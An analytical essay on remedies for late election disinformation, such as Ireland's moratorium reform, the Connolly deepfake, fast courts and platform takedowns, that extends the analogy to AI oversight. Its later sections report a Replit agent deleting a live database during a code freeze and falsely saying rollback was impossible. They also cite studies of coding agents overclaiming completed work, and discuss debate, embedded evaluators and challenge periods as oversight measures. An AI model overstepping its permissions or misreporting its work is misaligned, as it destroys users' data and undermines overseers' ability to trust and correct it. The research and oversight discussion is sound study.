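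## What has been tried to make answers faster

The most direct way to make answers faster is to allow them during the silence period, as Ireland has done for broadcasters. On 1 November 2024, four weeks before a general election, its media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, scrapped the ban on broadcast election coverage in the last hours before a vote. The regulator traces the ban to guidelines for the 1997 presidential election, when television and radio were the main sources of news. Elsewhere, governments, courts and platforms have mostly left silence periods unchanged and tried to speed up other steps, such as detecting fakes, ruling on them or taking them down.

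### Ireland's duty of extra care

Pressure for change grew after the referendums of March 2024, when a leaked document appeared just as the silence began. In May the minister for local government, Darragh O'Brien, warned that a late social media campaign by hostile actors "can only be met with silence from the broadcast media", according to JURIST's *Ireland Electoral Commission recommends removal of broadcast moratorium on election-related materials* (2024). In July Ireland's electoral commission, which is separate from the media regulator, recommended dropping the ban before the next vote. It called the rule "anomalous and open to potential exploitation", and repeated the warning when the ban ended (An Coimisiún Toghcháin, 2024).

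The regulator consulted on five options: keeping the ban, changing its length, narrowing it to certain kinds of coverage such as opinion polls, replacing it with a duty to take particular care, or abolishing it without a replacement. It did not consider extending the ban to newspapers and websites, because it had no legal power over them.

Coimisiún na Meán's *Moratorium Consultation Responses* (2025) reports that all seven broadcasters that replied wanted the ban removed. The association of independent stations called for complete abolition because of the risk the ban presented. RTÉ, the public broadcaster, complained that its website could report a late story based on disinformation while its television and radio services could not. The rule did not cover the website, but Coimisiún na Meán noted that RTÉ had in practice observed the silence there too.

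The public was less sure, with 52 per cent of the 1,000 adults in the regulator's survey calling the ban ineffective and 40 per cent calling it effective. Yet only 32 per cent wanted to remove all restrictions, while 41 per cent would have kept the ban as it was and 23 per cent wanted restrictions only while the polls were open. Those who wanted the ban removed most often said that people came across election coverage on social media or in newspapers anyway.

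The regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, chose the duty of care. The Irish Times' *Broadcast moratorium to be scrapped* (2024) reports that it covers the 24 hours before polling stations open and the hours of voting. RTÉ (2024) prepared to apply it for the first time on 28 and 29 November. Broadcasters may cover the election throughout, but they must take special care with material that they believe, or ought to believe, somebody is circulating to mislead people or cause harm. The regulator included true material in this because someone can time its release to exaggerate its importance. While people are voting, broadcasters may not report opinion polls or speculate about the result. The new period usually lasts 39 hours, seven more than the ban did.

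The reform shortens the last two steps of a correction, publishing it and getting it to people who rely on radio and television, but it doesn't help anyone notice or check a fake. The main drawback is that a newsroom may now repeat a forgery by mistake, or spread it further while debunking it. Because "care" is vague, a nervous editor could still hold back a correct denial until the polls had closed. Nobody appears to have counted how many late falsehoods Irish broadcasters have corrected under the new rule, or how many voters heard those corrections.

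### The fake withdrawal of Catherine Connolly

Late on Tuesday 21 October 2025, three days before Ireland's presidential election, a video in the style of an RTÉ news bulletin appeared on Facebook. A deepfake newsreader announced that Catherine Connolly, the favourite, had withdrawn. A deepfake Connolly confirmed it with regret, and a deepfake correspondent said that Friday's vote was cancelled and that her rival Heather Humphreys would win automatically. According to Culloty (2025), in *EDMO Ireland comments on AI-generated election disinformation*, the video appeared after that evening's television debate, but RTÉ's *Fresh AI concerns after quality of election deepfake* reports that it was circulating while Connolly was still taking part.

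Art O'Leary, who heads the electoral commission, later told a parliamentary committee that his staff had caught the video "within minutes of it appearing online", according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. But it stayed on Facebook for almost 12 hours, and people viewed it nearly 30,000 times and shared it nearly 200 times, according to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025).

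It isn't clear who finally got the video taken down. The Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* attributes the removal to concerns the electoral commission had raised, while The Irish Times reported that Meta acted after the Irish Independent newspaper contacted it. The video also drew tens of thousands of views on X.

Connolly called the deepfake video a "disgraceful attempt to mislead voters", said she was "absolutely" still a candidate and complained formally to the electoral commission, according to the BBC's *'Disgraceful' deep-fake AI video condemned by presidential candidate*. RTÉ's television news told a national audience about the fake within a day, when it interviewed a disinformation researcher on Wednesday evening.

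This can't be credited to the reform, because it could all have happened under the old rule. Under Coimisiún na Meán's *Read our Guidelines for broadcast coverage of electoral events* (2025), the duty of extra care began at seven on Thursday morning. The old ban would have begun at two that afternoon. By then Meta had removed the video, Connolly had answered it and RTÉ had covered it.

If the video had come out at the same hour on Thursday, a 12-hour delay would have kept it on Facebook until late morning on polling day. RTÉ's television report would have aired on Friday evening, while people were still voting. The old rule would have discouraged that report, although a bare statement that Connolly was still standing might have been allowed as an uncontroversial fact. The Connolly case didn't test the reform, which was meant for situations like this one.

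The result doesn't show what effect the video had either. Connolly had 38 per cent in a poll published the week before, against 20 per cent for Humphreys, and she won with about 63 per cent of first-preference votes. Turnout was 45.8 per cent, slightly higher than in 2018 according to International IDEA, so there is no visible sign that false news of a cancelled election kept many people at home. According to Ball, Vijay Rangarajan, chief executive of Britain's Electoral Commission, told a party conference that such a video would "move a significant amount of votes" in a British election, but the Irish election provides no evidence for that.

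### Slovakia's new offence

Slovakia kept its silence period after the forged recording of 2023 and has since made some breaches of it a crime. Národná rada Slovenskej republiky's *Zákon č. 416/2025 Z. z* (2025) added section 351a to the criminal code, effective 27 December 2025. Anyone who publishes information about parties or candidates during the silence "in connection with a foreign power or foreign agent" faces up to a year in prison. So does anyone with such a connection who breaks the rule that only parties and candidates may campaign. Companies can also commit the offence.

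The section covers both true and false information. A correction published during the silence period could in principle fall under it as easily as a forgery, if prosecutors could prove the foreign connection. They are unlikely to prosecute a candidate for denying that a recording is real, but an editor who had checked the recording with help from abroad would have another reason to consult a lawyer.

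On the morning of 11 December, a committee added the offence, section 351a, to a government bill that had mainly concerned petty theft, and parliament passed the bill that evening. Fifty-one members challenged it before the Constitutional Court, arguing that the existing fines were enough, that the wording was too vague for people to know what was criminal, and that fear of prison would discourage legitimate political speech. They also pointed out that in October 2025 the state election commission had supported lowering the minimum fines for breaking the silence, because some breaches were trivial and had no real effect on an election.

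In *Uznesenie Ústavného súdu Slovenskej republiky PL. ÚS 2/2026-28* (2026), published in March, the court agreed to hear the entire challenge. It suspended the part of the law on evidence from cooperating witnesses but left section 351a in force. Its choice is weak evidence of how the judges view the offence, because the challengers had asked them to suspend "at least" the part of the law that contained the witness rule.

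A criminal penalty doesn't shorten any of the steps between a forgery and its correction. At best it deters someone from releasing the forgery, and only if that person believes investigators could trace both the recording and the foreign link. More than two years after the 2023 election, nobody had publicly identified the maker of the clip. Any deterrent effect would also be very hard to measure, because researchers can't count forgeries that were never released.

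### Courts with a deadline

Poland and France both require judges to rule quickly on false election claims. Under article 111 of Poland's electoral code, a candidate or election committee can ask a regional court to ban untrue campaign material and order whoever spread it to publish a correction or an apology. The court has 24 hours to decide. The losing side then has 24 hours to appeal, the appeal court has another 24 hours to rule, and the correction must come out within 48 hours. The process takes five days if everyone uses the full time allowed, so it works much better against a lie told in the middle of a campaign than one told on the last weekend.

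Politicians do use it. In September 2018, during a local election campaign, a Warsaw appeal court ordered the prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, to correct a claim about how little the previous government had spent on local roads. He had made the claim about a week and a half earlier, and in that time a lower court had already ruled in his favour.

A court can order a correction only from somebody it can find. France's law of December 2018 on the manipulation of information partly avoids this problem, because a judge can order an online platform to stop a claim from spreading even if nobody knows who started it. The procedure is available in the three months before a national election. Prosecutors, parties, candidates and anyone else with an interest in the matter can apply. The judge has 48 hours to rule, and an appeal court has another 48.

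The conditions are strict. The claim must be false or misleading, likely to distort the vote, and spread deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means. The Conseil constitutionnel added that the falsity and the risk to the vote must be obvious.

In the first case under the law, two Communist politicians asked a Paris court in May 2019 to make Twitter remove a tweet by the interior minister, Christophe Castaner. He had written that May Day protesters had attacked a hospital, but they had entered its grounds, not attacked it. The court refused. It considered the tweet exaggerated but based on real events, and saw no proof that anyone was spreading it artificially. The ruling came more than two weeks after the tweet, because the court's 48-hour deadline starts only when somebody brings a case.

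The Slovak recording would probably have failed the same test. Even fact-checkers could not be certain that it was fake, so a judge might not have found it obviously false. Its spread also did not look artificial, because the former member of parliament who spread it most widely posted it under his own name.

Strict conditions protect people from hasty mistakes, which the European Court of Human Rights has found in several Polish cases. In *Kwiecień v. Poland* (2007), a voter had criticised a local official who was standing for election in an open letter. Polish judges treated the whole letter as false statements of fact without asking whether parts of it were opinion. The European court accepted that election disputes need quick rulings, but warned that speed must not unduly reduce the procedural protection of the parties, especially defendants.

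*Jezior v. Poland* (2020) shows another risk, that a court ruling quickly will punish whoever is easiest to reach. An anonymous visitor posted accusations against a mayor on a council candidate's blog. The candidate deleted them, but Polish courts still ordered him to apologise and pay money to charity. The European court found that this violated his freedom of expression. It does not object to the fast procedure itself. In *Staniszewski v. Poland* (2021), it upheld a ruling against a man who had published unverified allegations shortly before a local election.

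These courts establish more quickly that a claim is false, and the Polish ones can also force somebody to publish the correction. The European judgments show that the courts sometimes get it wrong. Those judgments came years after the elections, too late to undo the limits on what the defendants could say at the time. There seem to be no figures on how many voters who heard a false claim also heard the court-ordered correction.

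### Warning the victim

Britain's Electoral Commission is trying to shorten the first step, noticing the fake. Its planned three-hour warning system would use AI to scan social media posts, and staff would review whatever it flagged before contacting the candidate or party. Rangarajan chose that limit because a deepfake takes roughly three hours to go viral, though an ordinary tweet gets most of its views sooner.

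Ball reported the results of a pilot run during the local elections of May 2026. The AI analysed about three million posts and flagged 147. Reviewers judged ten of those to be seriously misleading, and the commission referred them to social media companies or the police. About 93 per cent of the flagged posts led to no referral, which is tolerable when people only have to read 147. Nobody knows how many misleading posts the AI missed, which is a more serious gap. Rangarajan said the ten had little effect on the elections, so the pilot could not show whether an early warning limits the damage.

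A mistaken removal silences somebody, which is more serious than the time a candidate loses to a mistaken warning. A mistaken warning becomes more dangerous if the commission's view is made public, because a politician could use it to disown an authentic recording. British ministers have run into the same problem. Mortimer (2026), in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*, reported on 1 December that they had turned down such a ban because there was no "reliable" way to tell what AI had made.

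Rangarajan also said that it was not the commission's job to settle rival claims between candidates. He wanted to concentrate on fakes that could disrupt the running of the election, such as a false announcement that a candidate had withdrawn. A forged private conversation might still lead to a warning, but the candidate would have to refute it herself. On polling day she would have to do so largely without broadcasters, who may not discuss election issues until the polls close.

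### Asking platforms to act

In the Connolly case, a prompt warning was not enough because the video stayed up for hours afterwards. The European Union has a rapid response system meant to shorten that delay. Approved organisations can use it to report election material directly to staff at several large platforms, which support the system as part of a voluntary code on disinformation. The system began with the European Parliament elections of 2024 and has since operated in national elections across the EU. X left the code in 2023 and does not take part.

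O'Brien and Culloty's *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?* (2026) records what happened to the 177 posts and accounts that their organisation, EDMO Ireland, reported over about five weeks around the 2025 presidential election.

| What EDMO Ireland reported | Items | Items on which platforms acted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Election disinformation | 85 | 13 |
| Illegal content, mainly pictures of marked ballots | 49 | 49 |
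| AI-made election content | 26 | 13 |
| Harassment and abuse | 13 | 9 |
| Incitement to violence | 2 | 2 |
| Political advertising | 2 | 1 |
| All items | 177 | 87 |

The platforms acted on about half of the reports, but photographs of ballots, which Irish law forbids people to share before the polls close, raised that figure considerably. Excluding the illegal content, they acted on 38 of 128 items, or 30 per cent. A moderator can recognise a photograph of a marked ballot at a glance, but needs more judgement to decide whether a claim about an election is false and whether it breaks the platform's rules.

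Even a finished fact-check did not always get false posts removed. O'Brien and Culloty reported to Meta six versions of a fabricated quotation in which a High Court judge questioned whether the nomination process was constitutional. They included a fact-check by TheJournal, Meta's fact-checking partner in Ireland. Meta left the posts up and replied that they did not break its rules. TikTok removed one of five very similar posts claiming that the government had banned candidates from running, and its staff could not explain why they had kept the other four.

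TikTok took an average of six hours to respond, Meta eight, and LinkedIn about 20. Those averages include refusals, and many of the reported items stayed online for days. The low rate of action does not prove that the platforms were usually wrong, since EDMO Ireland chose what to report and often disagreed with the platforms about what the rules covered. The figures also don't count posts that platforms removed by mistake. Still, they are the best measurement available of any of these remedies, and they suggest that reporting a falsehood directly to the platforms does little good when their rules don't cover it.

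The platforms also missed a simpler opportunity to act before the Connolly video appeared. The account that posted it, "RTÉ News AI", copied the broadcaster's name and style and had been publishing fake bulletins for weeks. RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election* describes one in which a deepfake presenter announced that 56 per cent of ballots were spoilt. Some of the bulletins had been on YouTube for more than a month. The Irish Post reported that the fake videos drew nearly 200,000 views on Facebook before Meta took them down.

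Anyone could have confirmed that the account did not belong to RTÉ without deciding whether a particular clip of a candidate was real. If Meta and YouTube had closed the account in September, the forger would have had to build a new audience before the election. But O'Brien and Culloty found that platforms judged each reported item without considering the record of the account behind it.

### Deadlines for removal

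India and Brazil require platforms to act. Since February 2026, Indian rules have given platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after a court or government order. The rules also require labels on realistic AI-made material. In 2024, the Election Commission of India had already told parties to remove deepfakes from their own accounts within three hours of learning about them.

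The three hours start with the order, so somebody must already have found the post and decided it is unlawful. The deadline cuts the time in which a platform's lawyers might object. If an official mistakes a genuine recording for a fake, or wants it gone for other reasons, it will probably disappear before anyone can appeal, and a later correction is of little use close to an election. The Election Commission's figures for the spring elections of 2026 don't show how many posts officials removed by mistake.

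Brazil's Superior Electoral Court went further for the elections of October 2026. It banned new AI-made or AI-altered content showing candidates from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, even if the content was labelled. This ban is narrower than Slovakia's silence period and better designed for victims, because it restricts the likely means of attack and still lets them respond. A candidate can film a denial with her phone, and a television station can report that a clip is fake, because neither needs AI to do so.

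Forgers will ignore the ban, so the ban depends on platforms recognising synthetic material. With no reliable test, platforms may have to rely on the word of the politician in the recording. If a real tape of a candidate taking a bribe came out two days before the vote, the candidate would have a strong reason to call it synthetic and demand its removal. The ban also doesn't cover forgeries made with ordinary editing or acting, which Dan found just as damaging as deepfakes. No study yet appears to have measured how much synthetic content the Brazilian rule kept from voters, or how much authentic material platforms removed along with it.

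### When a candidate cannot buy a reply

Buying adverts aimed at the same towns and age groups might be the surest way to reach the people who saw a fake, but platforms sometimes prevent this. Since 2020, Meta has refused new adverts about politics, elections and social issues in the week before US national elections. Adverts already running may continue, but advertisers cannot change their content. A campaign already running a general warning about fake recordings can therefore keep showing it, but cannot update it to mention a recording released the day before.

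Meta introduced the freeze because there may not be enough time to contest new claims in the last days of a campaign. Justice Black's objection to Alabama's silence law also applies to the freeze, because an attacker can launch a misleading advert just before it starts and the victim can't buy an advert in reply until after the vote. Unlike a silence law, the freeze doesn't restrict unpaid posts or news reports.

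In the EU, the restriction on political adverts now continues after the election. Google stopped accepting them there in September 2025 and Meta did so on 1 October, rather than comply with a new law on labelling and targeting them. When a video appeared to show Connolly withdrawing three weeks later, she therefore couldn't pay Facebook to show her denial to the people who had watched it. O'Brien and Culloty add that Google deleted its archive of earlier political adverts and that Meta removed the records of at least 83 from the Irish campaign, so outsiders are now less likely to spot misleading adverts from the past.

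Losing the ability to run political adverts may hurt campaigns less than they fear. Before the 2020 US presidential election, Hunt Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment with more than 60,000 Facebook and Instagram users, removing political adverts from some users' feeds for six weeks. This made almost no difference to what those users knew, whom they favoured or whether they voted. But these were ordinary campaign adverts, mostly for two very well-known candidates. An advert explaining that a recording people heard the day before is forged would give them new information, and nobody seems to have tested how many votes it would win back.

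## How AI oversight could avoid decisions based on claims no one has had time to check

A company can face much the same problem as a voter on the eve of an election. Suppose an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, reports that it has copied a database and asks permission to delete the original. The engineer who must answer has only a few minutes and saw none of the work. If the report is false and she approves the deletion, she will find out only after the original is gone.

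No election study tests whether its lessons apply to AI agents, so applying them to agents is an argument by analogy. The analogy fails in several ways, mostly to the engineer's advantage. She can usually delay a decision until the next day, whereas nobody can postpone polling day because of a suspicious recording. A correction also has to reach only her, rather than a hundred thousand people. And a log of the agent's commands can expose a false report as quickly as the list of candidates did in Buenos Aires, provided that the agent cannot edit the log.

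A forger also chooses when to release a false claim, while most false reports from AI agents appear to be errors. The prediction by Gratton and colleagues that false claims come out late therefore does not obviously apply to agents.

AI oversight has counterparts to election silence rules, such as confidentiality terms that keep an outside evaluator from publishing, or a freeze on changes that also forbids repairs. Justice Black's objection in *Mills v. Alabama* applies to any rule that restricts corrections more than claims.

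### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from instructions in plain English. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The agent deleted his live database anyway, during a code freeze he had declared.

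The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced. He did get the data back, though Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it manually.

The false statement about recovery resembles a late forgery more closely than the deletion does. Someone who believed it might start rebuilding on top of the damaged database, or let the last good backup expire. Lemkin could disprove it by trying a rollback. He had a reason to try because, as The Stack pointed out, Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that reverses database changes. But the guide referred to the development environment and the agent had deleted live data, so he could not have been certain from the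 guide that the rollback would work.

Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction that nothing in the system enforced, so it restrained him but not the agent, much as a silence period restrains candidates but not anonymous accounts. Taken literally, it would also have forbidden restoring the database, since a restore is itself a change.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". According to Fortune, the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and built a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation is the most useful change because it works even when the agent ignores its instructions and misreports what it has done.

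### Reports that a task is finished

Agents have improved a lot since then, but their reports remain unreliable. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of what the agents had done. Of these reports, 162 (37 per cent) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69 per cent overstated success.

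In one session, a user reported that a program could not find its database tables. The agent added code and said the tables would now exist in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code split its instructions into chunks and discarded any that began with a comment, which all of them did.

The 37 per cent includes any report with at least one claim that goes beyond the evidence, even if the report is long and the claim turns out to be true, so it is not a failure rate for tasks. Still, someone who accepts such reports unread will often be relying on something nobody has established.

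Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for moments when developers objected to what an agent had done. In 20,574 sessions they found 16,118 such moments, 23 per cent of which involved an agent misreporting its own work. These moments became less common between late 2024 and April 2026, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. Like a list of famous deepfakes, this count omits cases that nobody noticed.

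Controlled tests can catch the others. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 68 per cent of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96 per cent of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention what was left unread.

In *AgentSWE* (2026), researchers had agents build or improve other agents, then compared the final reports with the records. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a reviewer with little time can reasonably accept reports of failure and spend that time checking reports of success.

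Checking a claim takes little time, and it is much more useful before a deletion than after, when it helps very little. Yang and colleagues found that once a user challenged a claim, sorting it out took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, not counting the time the user spent reading and thinking.

### People who approve nearly everything

Asking a person for permission ought to give them a chance to check, but people rarely use it. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97 per cent of its requests to run commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users aren't checking.

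The company therefore paid 1,053 testers to work through a programming session in which one request had been replaced by an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing at stake, so professionals guarding a live system may do better. But low stakes don't easily explain why the testers got worse as the session went on. Anthropic also published the result in support of its own product, an automated check that reviews commands in place of the user.

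The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. Adding review by the tired testers would have stopped only six more, for a total of 943, and the other 110 would have passed both checks.

Users behave differently when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole piece of work, rejecting 39 per cent of these plans. People may have more opinions about plans, but plans also arrive less often and involve a decision users can understand. None of these users faced a deadline. They could have checked but did not, which is a different problem from a silence period and one that a longer wait would not solve.

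### What outside evaluators may publish

A company makes a larger decision when it releases a new model or starts using it internally. It reports that the risks are acceptable, and few outsiders can tell whether that is true. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outsiders often tested the finished model shortly before release. By then the company may have been using it for months, and some of the worst risks arise during that internal use.

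Reviews of a company's written reasoning can come even later. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its review in May, when the model was already public. METR found the report's evidence inadequate, partly because the survey behind it was small, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of new evidence that had appeared since the release, so it would probably have rejected Anthropic's argument at the time.

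Two arrangements announced in the autumn of 2026 bring evaluators in earlier. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts at six people. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations that would work inside OpenAI. The table compares three of the agreements.

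| Evaluator and company | Staff and time | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can say about that |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Whether it thinks the redactions are justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions | How the gaps limit its conclusions |
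| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

Anthropic gave up any veto over publication, according to a Ukrainian news report that also describes the redaction terms (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). OpenAI may ask its assessors to delay publication as well as redact. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way.

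Critics think OpenAI's terms give assessors too little access, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the access. The evaluator Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported in December that the limits might keep Apollo from reaching a definite answer.

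METR's work at Anthropic shows how much redaction can remove. Its staff spent from 12 August to 29 October there, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. The assessment began two months before the October announcement, and Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that the company had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

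A committee of the British parliament asked to see the missing material, and Anthropic refused. White (2026), who runs the company's British and Irish business, replied on 4 December that the information could help other developers speed up, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

That is a real drawback, though a smaller one than a silence period has. Anthropic did not suppress a conclusion it disliked, and White wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's findings. METR could also tell readers that the redactions mattered, which is like telling voters that a candidate is not free to answer. Redactions also don't have to damage a report. Earlier in the year METR assessed the risks from agents used inside four companies, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from cases it marks, nobody had removed anything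 important to its conclusions.

The ban on Transluce publishing anything about internal-only models is harder to defend, because outsiders know least about those models. OpenAI has partly made up for this by agreeing that an oversight committee of its foundation's board will receive the complete findings. If that committee can stop a model's use, the findings will reach people who can act on them, even though the public won't see them. But a right to publish or to brief a board doesn't protect anyone from a bad release unless the company waits for the findings before releasing the model.

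### Letting two sides argue in front of a judge

A decision-maker who can't check a claim may still be able to judge an argument between two people who can. AI researchers have tested this idea, which they call debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues gave human debaters a long story and a question about it with two possible answers. Each debater argued for one answer. The judge had not read the story and saw only the short passages of it that the debaters quoted.

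Judges picked the right answer 84 per cent of the time after a debate. Accuracy was 74 per cent when a single expert argued for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge could only question that expert. The lone expert is like an agent whose report nobody contests. Debates were also about a third shorter.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. A program checked every quotation against the story and showed the judge whether the words appeared there, so the judge could tell when a debater had invented a quotation. Human judges were 88 per cent accurate, compared with 60 per cent without debate. Weaker language models acting as judges were 76 per cent accurate, compared with 48 per cent without debate.

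The two models in the debate wrote their arguments for each round at the same time. If they had taken turns, the last to speak could have raised a point that the other had no chance to answer. Writing simultaneously gives neither side that advantage, but both can still raise new points in the final round, when the other can't respond. A judge could ignore new evidence in that round, much as France bans raising a new point of controversy at the end of a campaign.

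Debate helps less when the debaters know nothing the judge doesn't. Kenton and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind had weaker models judge stronger ones on several kinds of task. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every kind of task. They also did clearly better with debate than alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but results were mixed on mathematics, programming and logic.

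Later studies tested harder cases. In a 2025 experiment on disputed claims about COVID-19, Rahman and colleagues found that people judged about 10 per cent more accurately after an AI debate than after hearing one AI adviser. Debate also moved some judges who were initially sceptical of mainstream medicine towards the evidence. In the same year, Engels and colleagues estimated how often a weaker overseer would succeed against a much stronger system in four kinds of game, including debate. The overseer's estimated success rate was about 52 per cent in debate and 9 to 14 per cent in the other three. Although debate did best, an overseer who fails about half the time cannot be the only safeguard for an irreversible decision.

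A dishonest debater can also cheat without using any false quotations, by building an argument so tangled that its opponent knows it contains an error but can't find it in a reasonable time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed a form of debate meant to remove this advantage and proved that it works under certain assumptions.

In the database example, a second agent could read the first agent's logs and argue to the engineer that the copy is incomplete. She would then need to look only at the passage the two agents dispute. But the second agent needs the full logs. With only the first agent's summary, it would be like a journalist asked to check a recording without anything to compare it against.

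### How long a challenge period has to be

A challenge period is a fixed delay in which people can dispute a claim before anyone may act on it. Some blockchain networks depend on one. To save money, they process transactions outside the main Ethereum network, and an operator then puts down a deposit and posts the resulting balances to Ethereum. Anyone can recompute the balances. If nobody objects within about a week, Ethereum treats them as final and people can withdraw their money.

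If somebody objects, the two sides check whether they agree up to the midpoint of the calculation, then repeat this with whichever half contains the disagreement until a single step is left. For a calculation of a trillion steps, this takes only about 40 rounds. Ethereum then carries out the remaining step itself, and whoever was wrong loses the deposit. Nobody has to trust either side or repeat the whole calculation on the main network.

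Recomputing the balances takes much less than a week. The period is longer mainly because the objection also has to be recorded on Ethereum, and an attacker might pay the people who assemble its blocks to leave it out. The designers wanted others to have enough time to notice this and get around it. An election silence period could help a forger in the same way, by blocking a rebuttal until it is too late.

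The objection period therefore has to be longer than the time needed to detect the fault, prove it and deliver the objection, plus any time when nobody can act. In an invented example, an agent reports at six in the evening that it has copied a database, and the company will delete the original unless somebody objects.

| Step | Report on Tuesday | Report on Friday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A comparison at 2am finds missing records | 8 hours | 8 hours |
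| The alert waits until an engineer starts work at 9am | 7 hours | 55 hours |
| She proves that the copy is incomplete | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Her objection reaches the person who can stop the deletion | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Total | 21 hours | 69 hours |

A 24-hour period that starts on Tuesday is long enough, with three hours to spare. If it starts on Friday, it ends on Saturday evening, after the alert has sat unread for 16 hours. The company could allow three days, pay somebody to be on call or exclude weekends from the period.

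Faster proof would help in both cases. If the agent had to supply a count of records from both databases, the engineer might need half an hour instead of five hours, and Tuesday's total would fall to 16.5 hours. Detecting the fault sooner would not help, because an alert at five past six would still have to wait for her. It is worth finding out which step takes the most time before shortening a challenge period.

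The typical wait is also a poor basis for setting the length of the period. On X, a period equal to the median wait for a helpful Community Note would have ended with half of the notes still unpublished, some of them for days more.

### A wait before a new model helps to build the next

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed something like a challenge period for AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law for frontier companies that would include outside testing, embedded evaluators and "speed limits". The speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days between training a much stronger model and using it for research on the next one. He worries that models that improve their successors could speed up development beyond anyone's control.

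For now, Anthropic has promised a much shorter wait, covering the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The company is also delaying part of the training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, so an assessment of that length would fit into a 60-day wait but not a 14-day one. METR needed 85 days from arriving at Anthropic to publishing, which only a 90-day wait would allow. Apollo's project took four months, longer than any of these waits. These projects covered more than one model, and evaluators who already have desks and logins could start before training ends. Even so, two weeks is probably too short to investigate a surprising result, though it is enough to repeat known tests.

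The same METR staff published a second document on 5 November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. That finding came out 113 days after the date it concerned, and an early warning loses most of its value over such a delay, especially if models are improving at twice the old rate.

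Others doubt that the wait would slow development much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added it to a forecast of when AI might far exceed human abilities. In their forecast, a 60-day wait delayed that point by only about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Häggström thinks companies should stop development altogether. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

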